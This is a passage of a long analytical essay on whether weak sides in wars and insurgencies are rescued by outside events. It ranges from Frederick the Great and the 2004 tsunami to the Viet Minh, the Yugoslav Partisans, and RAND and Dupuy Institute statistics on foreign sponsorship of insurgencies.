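In August 1759 a Russian and Austrian army beat Frederick the Great of Prussia at Kunersdorf. He lost 19,000 men, had about 18,000 left, and wrote that he thought everything was lost. The road to Berlin was open, but the allies did not follow up their victory. Frederick called this the miracle of the House of Brandenburg, meaning his dynasty.

People now often use the name for a different piece of luck. By the end of 1761 Prussia was close to exhaustion, and Frederick had little hope of surviving another year of war. Empress Elizabeth of Russia, who detested him, died in January 1762. Her nephew and successor, Peter III, admired Frederick so much that he made peace in May and then lent him troops. Peter's wife, Catherine, overthrew him that summer and recalled the troops but did not resume the war. Austria could not defeat Prussia without Russia,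 and the war ended in 1763 with Frederick's territory intact.

The story was well known in Germany, and the Nazi leadership turned to it in the last weeks of the Second World War. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, had read to Hitler from Thomas Carlyle's biography of Frederick. When President Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, Goebbels telephoned Hitler to congratulate him and said this was the turning point. Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman, kept to the demand for unconditional surrender. The Soviet attack on Berlin began four days after Roosevelt's death. Hitler killed himself on 30 April, and Germany surrendered about a week later.

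The deaths of Elizabeth of Russia and Roosevelt had little in common except that each removed the leader of an enemy power. Elizabeth had a strong personal influence on Russia's part in the war, and her heir could reverse her policy by himself. Truman had been Roosevelt's vice-president, and Congress and the public supported the war. Stalin, whose armies were about to attack Berlin, was still alive. Frederick still had an army that could take advantage of a reprieve, and Austria was running out of money. By April 1945 Germany could not have recovered even if the Americans had halted.

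Even if the resemblance had been closer, Goebbels could not have estimated the chance of a rescue without considering all the rulers who had died during a war, including those whose deaths changed nothing or made matters worse. In Frederick's own war, for example, his most important ally, King George II of Britain, died in October 1760, and under George III the British government lost interest in Prussia and stopped paying its subsidy. Someone who knew only about Elizabeth's death, which came within fifteen months of George II's, would think that royal deaths were good for Frederick.

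People remember Elizabeth's death because its effect was so unusual. A famous rescue can show that such luck is possible, but its fame doesn't make it common. The Lithuanian partisans had made a similar mistake about 1941, when an invasion ended Soviet rule in Lithuania in a few days. That invasion came from Hitler, who had long wanted to conquer the Soviet Union, and no Western leader in 1945 had a comparable plan.

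### The tsunami of 2004

On 26 December 2004 an earthquake off Sumatra sent a tsunami across the Indian Ocean that killed almost a quarter of a million people. It struck Sri Lanka and the Indonesian province of Aceh, both of which had long separatist wars. The tsunami was an outside event that no government or rebel group had any influence over.

In Aceh, the 2004 tsunami led to peace. The Free Aceh Movement (GAM) had fought for independence for almost thirty years, but in August 2005 it agreed to disarm in return for self-government within Indonesia. According to Climate Diplomacy's *The Indian Ocean Tsunami of 2004 in Aceh, Indonesia*, Aceh would keep 70 per cent of the revenue from its natural resources, and observers from Europe and South-East Asia would monitor the agreement.

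In Sri Lanka, where Fernando (2015) puts the dead at nearly 36,000, the tsunami also raised hopes of peace. The Tigers and the government had been observing a ceasefire since 2002, but their talks had stalled. After the disaster, they agreed to set up a joint body to share out reconstruction aid. Sinhalese nationalists, from the country's majority population, opposed the plan, and it went on hold. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, found that the two sides were on the verge of war again ten months after the tsunami. Full-scale fighting resumed in 2006 and continued until the government destroyed the Tigers.

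The two wars were already moving in different directions before the tsunami. Gulf News' *2004 tsunami how Aceh recovered and Sri Lanka declined* notes that the Indonesian army had driven GAM back into the mountains, so its leaders had reason to accept less than independence. Indonesia had a new president who favoured talks, and contacts had begun before the disaster. The Tigers still had their own territory and armed forces to protect. In November 2005 they enforced a boycott of Sri Lanka's presidential election in the areas they controlled, which probably helped Mahinda Rajapaksa, who took a harder line against them, win narrowly.

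The tsunami also killed far more people in Aceh than in Sri Lanka, and it wrecked much of the province the war was being fought over. In Sri Lanka it hit Sinhalese, Tamil and Muslim areas, and most foreign aid went to the more accessible south, so the relief effort became a new source of dispute among the communities.

Researchers disagree about how much the tsunami contributed to peace in Aceh. The International Crisis Group thought it changed the psychology of both sides by showing them that they had more urgent things to do than fight, though it noted that Aceh also had other advantages that Sri Lanka lacked. *Conflict Resolution and Democratisation in the Aftermath of the 2004 Tsunami* argues that the tsunami was not decisive in Indonesia or Sri Lanka and generally strengthened existing political trends. The contrast between the two countries fits the second view better but doesn't rule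 out the first, because the Aceh talks began before the tsunami and could have failed without it, as earlier talks there had.

Fernando disputes that Sri Lanka's return to war was inevitable, and calls the tsunami a missed opportunity for negotiation. If it was one, the Tigers could not have taken it alone, because a side's ability to exploit an event also depends on its opponent. GAM was dealing with a government that wanted a settlement. Even so, the tsunami did not bring GAM the victory it had fought for, since Aceh is still part of Indonesia.

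### The missing list

The Forest Brothers held out for eight years but never got the opportunity that patient rebels seem to get in histories of the winners. Good judgment also separates winners from losers less clearly than the winners' memoirs suggest. In August 1864, the Confederates had stronger evidence that Lincoln would soon lose power than the guerrillas in Portuguese Guinea had, a year before the Lisbon coup, that Portugal's government would.

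Waiting for rescue also looks riskier when the failures are considered alongside the lucky rescues, because international upheavals do not particularly favour the weak. Tito's break with Stalin and the Algiers bargain each helped a government against its rebels. Movements with a sponsor are especially exposed to such events, and only statistics on many wars can show how often they survive them.

These cases cannot show how often waiting fails, because they were chosen from those historians know well. The Lithuanian partisans published newspapers, and the Soviet police kept files on them. A band of twenty that the police broke up in its first month may have left only a line in a court record, with nothing about what its members hoped for. Nobody has compiled a complete list of the weak sides that waited for an outside event, and probably nobody could. Adding a few famous losers to the famous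 winners reduces the selection effect, but by an unknown amount.

Even with perfect records, researchers would have to decide who counts as a loser. Lithuania and Estonia became independent when the Soviet Union broke up in 1990 and 1991, without the Western invasion that the Forest Brothers had expected. The Iraqi Kurds gained self-rule in 1991 after Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait and a US-led coalition defeated him. By then, one of Barzani's sons was among their leaders. Researchers who listed nations would count these as long waits that ended well, while those who listed armed movements would count the Forest Brothers as destroyed by the early 1950s and Barzani's revolt as crushed in 1975.

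## Rival movements that met the same event

The Forest Brothers never got the opening they were waiting for, so their defeat doesn't show how well they would have used one. Rival movements that met the same event but fared differently allow a fairer test of skill. In the model's terms, such rivals share an arrival rate, so researchers can look to their defeat rates and their capacity to exploit the event to explain why they fared differently.

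During the Second World War, rival movements met the same outside event in China, Vietnam and Yugoslavia. In China, Communist and Nationalist guerrillas both operated behind Japanese lines. In Vietnam, the communist-led Viet Minh took power ahead of several nationalist parties when Japan surrendered in August 1945. Germany and Italy invaded Yugoslavia in 1941, and the communist-led Partisans and the royalist Chetniks fought each other as well as the occupiers. The Partisans won.

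| | Viet Minh | Vietnamese nationalist parties | Partisans | Chetniks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | One small party leading a broad front | Several parties with separate leaders | Party network older than the war | Mostly local forces |
| Local reach | Strong in the north, weak in the south | Some groups in northern towns, many leaders in China | Several nationalities, mainly in the west | Mostly Serbs, mainly in the east |
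| Readiness | Orders in March 1945 to prepare a rising | Armed units waiting for Chinese permission | Fighting since 1941 | Saving strength for an Allied landing |
| Help from abroad | A few American arms | Chinese or Japanese patrons | Very little before spring 1944 | Small British supplies until late 1943 |

### Vietnam in August 1945

From 1940 Japan kept troops in French Indochina, which included Vietnam, but let French officials keep governing. In January 1945 American carriers raided the coast, which convinced Japan that an invasion was coming, and on 9 March Japanese troops overthrew the French to keep them from helping the invaders. Japan let Vietnam's emperor, Bao Dai, declare independence and appoint a government, but by then Japan could not replace the French administration. The historian Tønnesson, in *The August Revolution of 1945*, describes the result as a local power vacuum.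 When Japan surrendered on 15 August, its soldiers had little reason to keep fighting.

The veteran communist Ho Chi Minh founded the Viet Minh in 1941 as a front for everyone who wanted independence. The Indochinese Communist Party, which controlled it, had only about 5,000 members. On 19 August 1945 crowds led by Viet Minh activists took over government buildings in Hanoi, as others did in other towns. *The Vietnamese August Revolution Reinterpreted* (1971) finds that the Viet Minh had formal power in nearly every province within twelve days. On 2 September Ho proclaimed the Democratic Republic of Vietnam.

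Local activists acted without direction from the party's leaders, who were meeting in a village 80 miles from Hanoi. The leaders could hear the news on the radio but could not send instructions to distant members, and their order for a general rising became known only after the rising was over. The activists, carrying spears, machetes and old muskets, held demonstrations to see how the Japanese would react, and seized power when they met no resistance.

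But the party had prepared those activists. On 12 March, three days after the Japanese coup, its general secretary, Truong Chinh, issued instructions to get ready for a rising when Allied troops landed to fight Japan. Couriers took them to branches across the north and into the north-central provinces. The Allies never landed, but the preparations probably helped local communists act quickly when Japan surrendered. The party had also won support by organising raids on rice stores during a famine that killed one to two million people. That support also owed something to outside events, because the American carrier raid had sunk small ships that could have brought rice from the south.

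The communists' nationalist rivals had relied much more on others. In May 1945 the Vietnam Nationalist Party, whose leaders were exiled in southern China, formed a coalition with the Dai Viet parties inside Vietnam, some of which had ties to the Japanese. Marr (2013), in *The Role of Political Parties in the DRV*, calls this a disastrous choice for the Nationalist Party, because it left the work inside the country to the Dai Viet while the communists were sending in their own people. When Japan surrendered, the Nationalist Party's armed units were still waiting across the border for Chinese permission to enter.

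The Dai Viet came closer to stopping the Viet Minh. On the evening of 17 August their most effective leader, Truong Tu Anh, marched 250 men into Hanoi, but they did not resist the crowds two days later. On the night of the takeover, Dai Viet and Nationalist Party members met and failed to agree on a countercoup. Floods on the Red River were delaying reinforcements from the provinces, and the Dai Viet units soon left the city.

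Another group of exiles, the Vietnam Revolutionary League, expected to return with the troops of its patron, General Zhang Fakui, but Chiang Kai-shek assigned the occupation of northern Vietnam to a different general. Chinese commanders then made the League leave some of its people in each town on the way, and its leader reached Hanoi with only a small guard, two weeks after Ho's proclamation.

The flood and Chiang's choice of general were bad luck, but the League's plan depended heavily on one patron's decisions. The Viet Minh also had foreign support. According to the historian Moïse, some American officers in Asia gave Ho arms and equipment, though he never made contact with Washington. The communists did not need those officers' permission to act.

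The Viet Minh's record in southern Vietnam is a further test, because the party was much weaker there when Japan surrendered. The French had arrested or executed its southern leaders after a failed uprising in November 1940. By 1945 the south had two rival communist committees, and the Cao Dai and Hoa Hao religious movements had large followings and their own armies. The communists took Saigon as part of a coalition but held it for only about a month. British troops who had landed to disarm the Japanese rearmed French prisoners of war and helped them regain control on 24 September.

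The contrast fits the view that organisation mattered, but the occupiers also differed. The Chinese army in the north pressed Ho to share power with his rivals but let his government survive, and French troops returned there only after an agreement in March 1946. If the British had occupied Hanoi, Ho might have lost it as quickly as the southern communists lost Saigon. His government also used force to keep its lead, crushing the rival parties in the north with arrests and assassinations after the Chinese left.

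### Partisans and Chetniks

In Yugoslavia, the Chetniks eventually lost but had the better sponsors at first. The government in exile backed them and their leader, Draža Mihailović, and the first British officers to reach the country joined them. Even the Soviet Union initially wanted Tito's Partisans to fight as the Chetniks' allies. By the end of 1941, German reprisals had cost the Partisans much of their support in Serbia, and the Chetniks joined German and Serbian collaborationist forces in driving out Tito's leadership.

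The Partisans rebuilt in Croatia and western Bosnia. Hoare (2002), in *Whose is the Partisan movement?*, attributes their strength there to the combination of the organisation the Communist Party had built in Croatia during the 1930s and a Serb uprising against the Ustasha. The Ustasha were Croatian fascists who ran a puppet state in Croatia and Bosnia and were killing Serbs on a genocidal scale. At the end of 1941, Serbs made up about a third of that state's population but perhaps 95 per cent of the Partisans there.

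The Partisans then recruited many non-Serbs as well. Croats in Dalmatia joined because the Ustasha had given much of their coast to Italy, and some Bosnian Muslims joined because they feared the Chetniks. By Tito's figures, Serbs made up 44 per cent of all Partisans in May 1944 and Croats 30 per cent. The Ustasha's cruelty gave both resistance movements a chance to recruit Serbs, but the Chetniks were a Serb national force and could not easily attract the Muslims and Croats who were also turning against the occupation.

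Mihailović believed that he could do little against the Germans alone and should prepare to support an Allied invasion, according to War History Online. The policy was reasonable, since open resistance had just ruined the Partisans in Serbia. But Osprey Publishing's *Partisan War in Yugoslavia 1941-44* notes that the Chetniks also made deals with Italian and German forces, partly to survive. That invasion never came, and the deals, though they lowered his risk of defeat by the Germans, made the British doubt that he was worth supporting.

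Chetnik sympathisers have often argued that Allied supplies turned the Partisans into an effective army. Ritchie, in *Air Power and Special Operations*, shows from official records that the supplies came too late for that. In the second half of 1943, air deliveries to both movements together averaged 45 tons a month. The Partisans in Croatia, the largest force in the country, could hope for one planeload a week in good weather, and in November and December they got nothing. Deliveries to the Partisans averaged 84 tons a month in early 1944, then rose to between 900 and 1,000 tons a month in the spring and summer. By then the Partisans were already by far the stronger movement. In 1943 they had depended much more on weapons taken from Italian troops after Italy's surrender that September.

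Allied help came largely because the Partisans had already succeeded, but it also depended on geography. In January 1943 the Allies decided to invade Sicily, which made Croatia and Slovenia valuable because both bordered Italy. The Partisans were doing nearly all the fighting in those two regions. In November Churchill's envoy, Fitzroy Maclean, recommended supporting the Partisans alone, and Mihailović received no more supplies. On 1 December Churchill, Roosevelt and Stalin agreed at Tehran to supply the Partisans "to the greatest possible extent", in the words of the State Department's *The Military Agreement*.

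The Partisans were closer to the border that later mattered most to the Allies partly because their defeat in Serbia in 1941 had pushed them west. If the Allies had put their main effort into Greece instead of Italy, the Chetniks' position in Serbia might have looked more useful.

The Partisans remained fairly weak in Serbia until the Soviet army arrived in the autumn of 1944. They had 28 Serbian brigades in June and 60 by the end of the year, many of them filled by conscription. Their own efforts do more to explain why they were the leading resistance movement by 1943 than how quickly they took over Serbia.

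### Why one winner proves little

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of skill, because the Viet Minh and the Partisans also differed from their rivals in where they operated, who helped them and how strong they were when the event came. Some of that strength was due to luck. Truong Chinh's group in northern Vietnam came to lead the party because the French had destroyed the southern leadership in 1940, after a rising that the northerners had not joined.

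If organisation made no difference and each country had two evenly matched movements, the better organised movement would still win in both countries one time in four. Historians also know who won before they judge which movement was better organised, which may make them more likely to pick the winner.

A small lead can grow until it looks like a large difference in skill. Once Ho had proclaimed a republic, his rivals had to support it or face accusations of treason. The British stopped supplying the Partisans' competitors after the Partisans pulled ahead. A movement that got its first advantage by accident could have gained a good deal from such decisions.

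Even so, chance alone does not convincingly explain these outcomes. The party sent out instructions and infiltrated its people into Vietnam before Japan surrendered, so the victory cannot have caused either. The Partisans also overtook a rival that started with better foreign connections, which makes it harder to argue that they won only because the Allies picked them.

### When a bullet misses

In *Hit or Miss?*, the economists Jones and Olken (2007) avoided comparing such different rivals by studying the role of chance in attempts to assassinate national leaders. Countries where someone attacks the leader are not typical, because assassins are more likely to strike during a war or against an autocrat. But once an attacker has fired, a small accident can decide whether the leader dies. In 1939 bad weather forced Hitler to take a train instead of flying, so he left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes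 before the explosion of a bomb that would probably have killed him.

Jones and Olken searched newspaper archives and found 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004. In 251 of them the attacker used the weapon, and 59 leaders died. The other 192 attacks show roughly what would have happened if those leaders had lived. Jones and Olken compared the two groups of countries in the year before the attack and found them similar in their political systems, their involvement in war, and their leaders' age and time in office. Of the eight features compared, only population clearly differed, and one such difference could easily arise by chance.

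When an attack killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy by the following year than when the autocrat survived. The gap was 19 points after ten years but much smaller after twenty. Killing a democratic leader had no detectable effect on the political system.

The effects on war were weaker and less consistent. If a country was already fighting a major war, the leader's death made the war 25 percentage points less likely to continue. But this result was only marginally significant, and it disappeared after 1945, when there were few such cases. Limited evidence suggests that smaller conflicts tended to intensify after a leader's death. A leader's death had no clear effect on whether a new war began.

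These results contradict the view that accidents affect only the details of history, but they also show that accidents can leave much unchanged. If killing an autocrat never prevented a move to democracy, a difference of 13 points means that the result of the attack determined whether the country moved to democracy in about one case in eight. In the other seven, the country would have had the same kind of government at the end of the following year whether the autocrat lived or died.

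A chance event can also matter a great deal in one country even if such events have very little effect on average. About three in four attacks on leaders failed, and Jones and Olken found signs that surviving autocrats tightened their grip slightly. Across successes and failures, they estimated that an attempt on a leader's life had little effect on the likelihood of democracy. This estimate is less certain than the others because it compares years with an attack to years without one.

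The study suggests that a weak side has more to gain from an accident when its enemy depends on one ruler, although the study was not about rebels and a move to democracy is not the same as a rebel victory. Russia depended on Elizabeth in this way when it fought Frederick the Great, but the United States did not depend on Roosevelt in its war against Hitler.

### The argument from preparation

Truong Chinh had an obvious reason to deny that his party had been lucky. In *The August Revolution* (1946), he attacked people who said that the party had won power by chance. He admitted that the world war had created an extremely favourable opportunity, but argued that it would have come to nothing without a united people and a party to lead them. *The Vietnamese August Revolution Reinterpreted* also concludes that both luck and leadership were needed, so it makes little sense to ask exactly how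 much of the credit belongs to the party.

Truong Chinh exaggerated the party's leadership. He claimed that it had chosen the right moment to strike, although Japan's surrender had surprised the party, and that it had correctly foreseen an inevitable clash between the Japanese and the French. Tønnesson replies that the clash was not inevitable, because Japan would have let the French go on governing if it had not feared an Allied landing.

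A better argument for preparation is that, although outside events are hard to predict, a movement with local branches, loyal members and a habit of acting without orders can use many kinds of event. The Viet Minh, for example, prepared for an invasion and were able to use that preparation when Japan surrendered instead. Such a movement can benefit from opportunities that its rivals would waste.

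The imaginary movement in the model has a one-in-six chance of victory. If it prepares so well that it never wastes an opportunity, its chance doubles to one in three. If preparation also lets it use a second, equally common kind of event, its chance rises to one in two. The argument is therefore strong, since preparation can triple the chance of victory without making any event more frequent.

But the movement still loses half the time, because the enemy destroys it before either kind of event occurs. Better preparation can reduce that danger if it makes the movement harder to find, but it can't cause the event. Tønnesson thinks that without the Japanese coup of March 1945, the August Revolution would not have happened when it did, or the French would have crushed it. Wright (1985) complains in *The Political Economy of the Yugoslav Revolution* that political analysts tend to overlook how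 many socialist revolutions came out of general wars.

The Vietnamese communists later tried to produce a popular rising themselves. In early 1968 they launched the Tet Offensive, a carefully prepared attack on Saigon, Hue and many other towns in South Vietnam, but no rising followed. Tønnesson suggests that Truong Chinh's account of 1945 may have been partly responsible, because it encouraged the party's leaders to believe that a well-organised party could plan a rising. The offensive did weaken the American will to continue the war, a result they had not prepared for.

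## What statistics on many insurgencies show

By the time of the Tet Offensive, the Vietnamese communists had a great deal of Chinese and Soviet help. Jeffrey Record, an American professor of strategy, wrote in *The American Way of War* (2006) that "few if any insurgencies have won without" outside help.

The eleven wars in Record's *Beating Goliath* (2009) also link outside help to victory by the weak side, but he chose them largely because the weak side had won, so they can't show how often movements with help lost. *How Insurgencies End* (2010), by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki for RAND, an American research organisation, examines 89 insurgencies, including many that failed. The insurgents had outside help in 25 of the 26 wars that the government lost and in 16 of the 28 that it won. Help was much more common among the winners, which supports Record, but more than half of the losers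 also had it.

### Did Castro win without help?

Cuba is the best-known candidate for an unassisted victory. Fulgencio Batista seized power there in a coup in 1952. Fidel Castro attacked an army barracks the next year, went to prison, and after his release raised a force of exiles in Mexico. Some 80 men sailed for Cuba in November 1956, according to *Cuban Revolution 1956–59*, a US Army War College case study (Rhodes, 2023). Batista's troops attacked within days, and only about 20 of the rebels reached the Sierra Maestra mountains.

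In the summer of 1958 Batista launched a last offensive. He had 30,000 to 40,000 soldiers, and Castro had perhaps 300 full-time fighters. The rebels won several well-publicised fights and kept their force together. Many of Batista's soldiers then deserted or changed sides, other rebel groups accepted Castro's leadership, and Batista was defeated by the end of the year.

Chalmers Johnson argued in 1962 that the guerrillas in China and Cuba had won without secure refuges or sources of supply abroad. Reider (2014) reviews the research in *External Support to Insurgencies* and disagrees with Johnson about the general importance of foreign help, but accepts his point about Cuba because Batista's government was so corrupt.

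However, Castro benefited when the United States withdrew its political and military support from Batista in March 1958, a few months before the offensive. The withdrawal further weakened an already demoralised army, and Connable and Libicki treat it as one of several causes of Batista's fall. It was probably in part an induced event, since the war and Batista's violence had exhausted American patience. Cuba is therefore a good example of a movement that won without a sponsor, though an outside event helped it win.

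Ernesto "Che" Guevara, who had fought beside Castro, tried and failed to repeat the Cuban success in other countries. RAND cites an estimate that every Latin American rising on the Cuban model failed, most of them so completely that even their names are lost. This suggests that Castro owed much to having Batista as his opponent. James Cross, whose 1963 book Reider summarises, thought that guerrillas had little chance against a reasonably competent and responsive government unless they had large-scale support across a land border. Cross and Johnson could both be right, since Batista's government was neither competent nor responsive.

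### RAND's 89 insurgencies

Connable and Libicki counted a war as decided if one side clearly won. They grouped movements by whether they had a state sponsor, help only from non-state groups such as emigrants, or no help. They also recorded how often a state sponsor withdrew.

| Help for the insurgents | Insurgents won | Government won | Mixed result | Unresolved in 2010 | Insurgents' share of decided wars |
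|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State sponsor that stayed | 19 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 86% |
| State sponsor that withdrew | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 20% |
| Non-state help only | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 44% |
| No help | 1 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 8% |

State-sponsored movements won 21 of their 32 decided wars, or about two for each one they lost. When the sponsor withdrew completely, they lost four wars for each one they won. In RAND's summary of their study, Connable and Libicki call the effect of withdrawal one of their most statistically robust findings. The two-to-one ratio includes movements whose sponsors left, so those that kept their sponsors did even better. Movements with no outside help rarely won, though their record is less certain because the study's text gives them three victories in 18 wars and its table gives them one in 22.

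The difference in success between rebels who kept their sponsors and rebels who lost them probably overstates the effect of the sponsor's decision. A state may abandon rebels because they are losing, and it has less time to abandon rebels who win quickly. The Greek Communists were already in serious trouble when Yugoslavia closed its border in 1949. The Iraqi Kurds are better evidence of the effect of losing a sponsor, since the Shah dropped them as part of a bargain with Iraq rather than because their war was hopeless.

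Sanctuary shows a similar pattern. Of the 26 winning movements, 23 had somewhere safe to train and recover. But movements that sheltered in a country too weak to expel them did no better than average. Connable and Libicki suggest that sanctuary may matter mainly as a sign of wider support from the state that offers it.

The type of government also mattered. In RAND's study, anocracies, or governments that were democratic in name only, won one decided war and lost seven. A movement facing such a government may need less help than one facing a stable democracy or an efficient dictatorship.

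In a later and larger study, Seth Jones examined 181 insurgencies since the Second World War. RAND's *New Book Provides a Timely Guide to Understanding Insurgency Warfare* (2016) reports his finding that insurgents were most likely to lose when they brutalized civilians on a large scale and failed to win support from a great power. This suggests that both choice and luck matter, since a movement's leaders can usually decide how it treats civilians but can only ask for a great power's support.

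### Does it pay to hold out?

The insurgencies RAND studied had a median length of ten years. Many rebels and soldiers have believed that time favours the weak side. Mao thought that a guerrilla movement became almost impossible to destroy once 15 to 25 per cent of the population supported it. Thomas Hammes, an American writer on insurgency, said that the Iraqi insurgents of 2004 only had to keep fighting until their opponents went home.

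RAND's counts don't support the general belief that a movement's chances improve the longer it lasts. Of the wars decided in their first ten years, insurgents won 13 and governments 11. In the second ten years each side won 10. After that governments won seven and insurgents three. Connable and Libicki conclude that governments do slightly better as wars go on, but they describe the relationship as weak, and the ten wars that lasted more than 20 years are too few to show much about wars of that length.

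On RAND's figures, a movement that tries to outlast its enemy does not become more likely to win the longer it survives. Rebels in their fifteenth year have no better chance of eventually winning than they had at the start, though they have seen many of their rivals destroyed and may feel that they have proved themselves.

Connable and Libicki found that movements defeated after about 20 years had often lost popular support. Some had changed their aims in ways that alienated people, some had used indiscriminate terror, and others had faced governments that offered reforms. The pattern may also partly reflect which movements last that long. If those with the best sponsors and the weakest opponents win early, most of those still fighting after 20 years will have poorer prospects, even if the length of the war did not weaken them.

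Hammes was also describing a war against a foreign army. American soldiers in Iraq could go home, but most governments cannot leave their own country. Connable and Libicki found impatience common among foreign powers that helped fight insurgents. Holding out may therefore work better against an occupier than against a local government.

The same counts allow a rough estimate of the defeat rate. In their first ten years, the 89 insurgencies fought for a combined total of about 640 years and governments won 11 times, so the chance of outright defeat was about 1.7% a year. In the second ten years it was about 3.6% a year. Both figures are far below the 10% a year of the imaginary movement in the model. But the list leaves out movements that failed early, such as Castro's forgotten imitators, and including them would raise the rate considerably.

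### The Dupuy Institute's 83 wars

The Dupuy Institute, an American organisation that studies military history, reached a different result from RAND on foreign help. In *Third-Party Insurgencies*, the institute's director, Lawrence, reports counts for 83 wars since 1945, grouped by how much outside support the insurgents had.

Insurgents who relied mainly on resources from their own country won seven of 23 wars and lost 11, with no clear winner in five. Those with some outside support won 18 of 44 wars and lost 20, with no clear winner in six. Those with considerable outside support won five of 14 wars and lost nine. The categories did not apply to the other two wars, both of which the insurgents lost.

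The insurgents therefore won 30% of the wars they fought mainly alone, 41% of those with some support and 36% of those with considerable support. Without the unclear results, the figures are 39%, 47% and 36%. Lawrence found no correlation between support and outcome. He adds that, if there was any trend, insurgents with considerable support lost more often than those without it. They did lose 64% of their wars, compared with 48% for insurgents who fought mainly alone, but only because all their wars had a clear winner. Among decided wars, the difference is negligible, at 64% to 61%.

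Fourteen wars are also too few to measure the value of considerable support precisely. Five victories in 14 would not be surprising if the true chance of victory were anywhere from about 13% to 65%, so the Dupuy figures can't rule out a substantial benefit from a committed sponsor. They are stronger evidence against the claim that almost nobody wins without foreign help, because seven mainly home-grown movements won.

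### Why the counts disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how each study classifies outside help. A movement that received a few shipments of rifles from abroad had some help in RAND's terms, but a researcher could still describe it as mainly indigenous. RAND's list includes five winners without a state sponsor, close to Dupuy's seven. The studies differ more on movements with help. State-sponsored insurgents won 66% of decided wars in RAND's list, while insurgents with some or considerable support won 44% in Dupuy's.

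The choice of wars also differs, as Dupuy's list includes peacekeeping operations and other interventions as well as insurgencies. That alone does not explain the result, because Lawrence still found no correlation among the 62 wars that were clearly insurgencies, or among the 36 in which insurgents fought a foreign force.

Researchers also have to judge how much help a movement received and how much it mattered. Connable and Libicki relied on RAND's own specialists, who filled in surveys about each war, and admit that this was somewhat subjective. The specialists knew which side had won, so they may have remembered a winner's foreign arms more readily than a loser's.

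Even the result of a war can be hard to classify. In 1958, French troops in Algeria completed a barrier of electric fencing and mines along the Tunisian and Moroccan borders. Historians cited by Reider estimate that closing the borders cut rebel infiltration by as much as 90%, and he considers this a major cause of the French military victory. Algeria still became independent in 1962. One researcher could count the war as a government victory after the rebels lost their foreign supplies, and another as a rebel victory despite that loss. The same problem arises with Kenya, where Britain defeated the Mau Mau revolt in the 1950s but left in 1963.

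A strict definition can exclude relevant facts, as it does for Cuba. Rhodes records Castro as having no external sanctuary because the study counts only sanctuary in a bordering country, and Cuba is an island. She notes separately that he had organised his force in Mexico.

Reider reports that Christopher Paul, Colin Clarke and Beth Grill studied 30 insurgencies and found that tangible support perfectly predicted which side won. They defined tangible support as the insurgents' ability to obtain and replace people, equipment, money, intelligence and sanctuary. A movement that can still replace all its losses is unlikely to be losing the war, so this definition comes close to including the outcome, which makes the perfect prediction less impressive.

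Reider concludes that the evidence overwhelmingly shows foreign support to be decisive. But much of that evidence comes from studies of the same wars, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation. Other studies are very small. One that Reider cites covers twelve civil wars of the 1970s. Outsiders helped the insurgents in 42% of these wars, which accounted for 83% of the successful insurgencies. The percentages imply that all five movements with help succeeded, along with one of the seven without it. The contrast is striking, but judging two or three of the wars differently would greatly weaken it.

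### Which rebels find a sponsor

A sponsor may choose rebels who were already likely to win. Suppose there are 50 strong movements, each with a 60% chance of victory, and 50 weak ones, each with a 10% chance. Foreign states back 40 of the strong movements and 10 of the weak ones, but their help has no effect. The backed movements will still win half their wars on average, and the others a fifth. A researcher who could not see how strong the movements were at the start would credit the sponsors with the difference.

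Idean Salehyan, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and David Cunningham found in *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups* (2011) that moderately strong rebels were the most likely to receive foreign support. Sponsors have little to gain from backing very weak rebels, and very strong rebels have less reason to accept help that gives a foreign government influence over them. Support was also more common where rebels had sympathisers abroad and where another state was already helping the government.

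This pattern could distort the figures in both directions. If sponsors avoid the weakest movements, those without help will do badly whether or not help matters. If the strongest movements don't need a sponsor, some of them will win alone and make sponsors look less useful. Sponsors may also step in to rescue a movement already in trouble, which could help explain why Dupuy's best-supported insurgents did no better than the rest.

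RAND's figures for governments suggest that rescues do distort such comparisons. Governments won 22 of 39 decided wars without outside intervention, four of nine when foreign forces intervened directly, and two of six with only indirect help. Much of the difference may exist because governments received help when they were already losing, since winning governments seldom need foreign troops. Connable and Libicki suspect that foreign support also makes governments dependent, and sometimes it probably does.

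Geographic isolation offers somewhat better evidence, because losing does not cause it. Reider describes three revolts that geography largely cut off from foreign help: the Huk rebellion in the Philippines, the communist revolt in Malaya and the Mau Mau revolt in Kenya. All three failed, though Castro won on the island of Cuba. The failures fit the view that outside help matters, but each revolt had other difficulties. For example, the Mau Mau drew mainly on one ethnic group, and the Philippine government combined military operations with reform.

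### What help does for a weak side

Recording sponsorship only as yes or no also lumps together very different kinds of help. Byman, Chalk and colleagues point out in *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements* that some support allows insurgents to survive a ferocious attack or a loss of popularity, while other kinds add much less to their success. In the model's terms, a safe base across the border mainly lowers the defeat rate, while heavy weapons mainly raise the capacity to exploit an opening.

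North Vietnam received enough foreign aid both to survive and to win. Connable and Libicki's RAND study cites Record's figures for Chinese deliveries between 1964 and 1975, which include 1.9 million small arms and 560 tanks. China may also have had 150,000 troops in North Vietnam at the peak in 1967. Connable and Libicki agree with Record that, without Chinese and Soviet aid, the North could at best have kept up an insurgency, perhaps a small one, and could hardly have conquered the South with an army.

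A movement can have many sponsors and still get little help. About a dozen governments supported UNITA, one of three movements that fought Portuguese rule in Angola, at various times. China gave its leader, Jonas Savimbi, some training and a few weapons in the 1960s, then lost interest. Egypt became its main supplier but sent too little. When the Lisbon coup of 1974 opened the way to independence, UNITA was the smallest of the three movements, with 2,000 to 3,000 fighters.

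South Africa invaded in 1975 to support UNITA and its ally. The Soviet Union then sent tanks, rockets and aircraft to their rival, the MPLA, and Cuba sent thousands of troops. The MPLA kept the capital and became the government. Portugal had given all three movements the same opportunity, and the one with the most committed sponsor took power. UNITA fought on until Savimbi's death in 2002, and in a simple table it also counts as a movement with state support.

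### Sponsors on both sides

Foreign states intervened in 145 of 187 civil war episodes, according to Han and Keskin's *The Dynamics of Competitive Intervention* (2025). In 66 of those 145, both the government and the rebels had foreign support. The figures come from an Uppsala University dataset that records who supported whom and is more detailed than RAND's categories.

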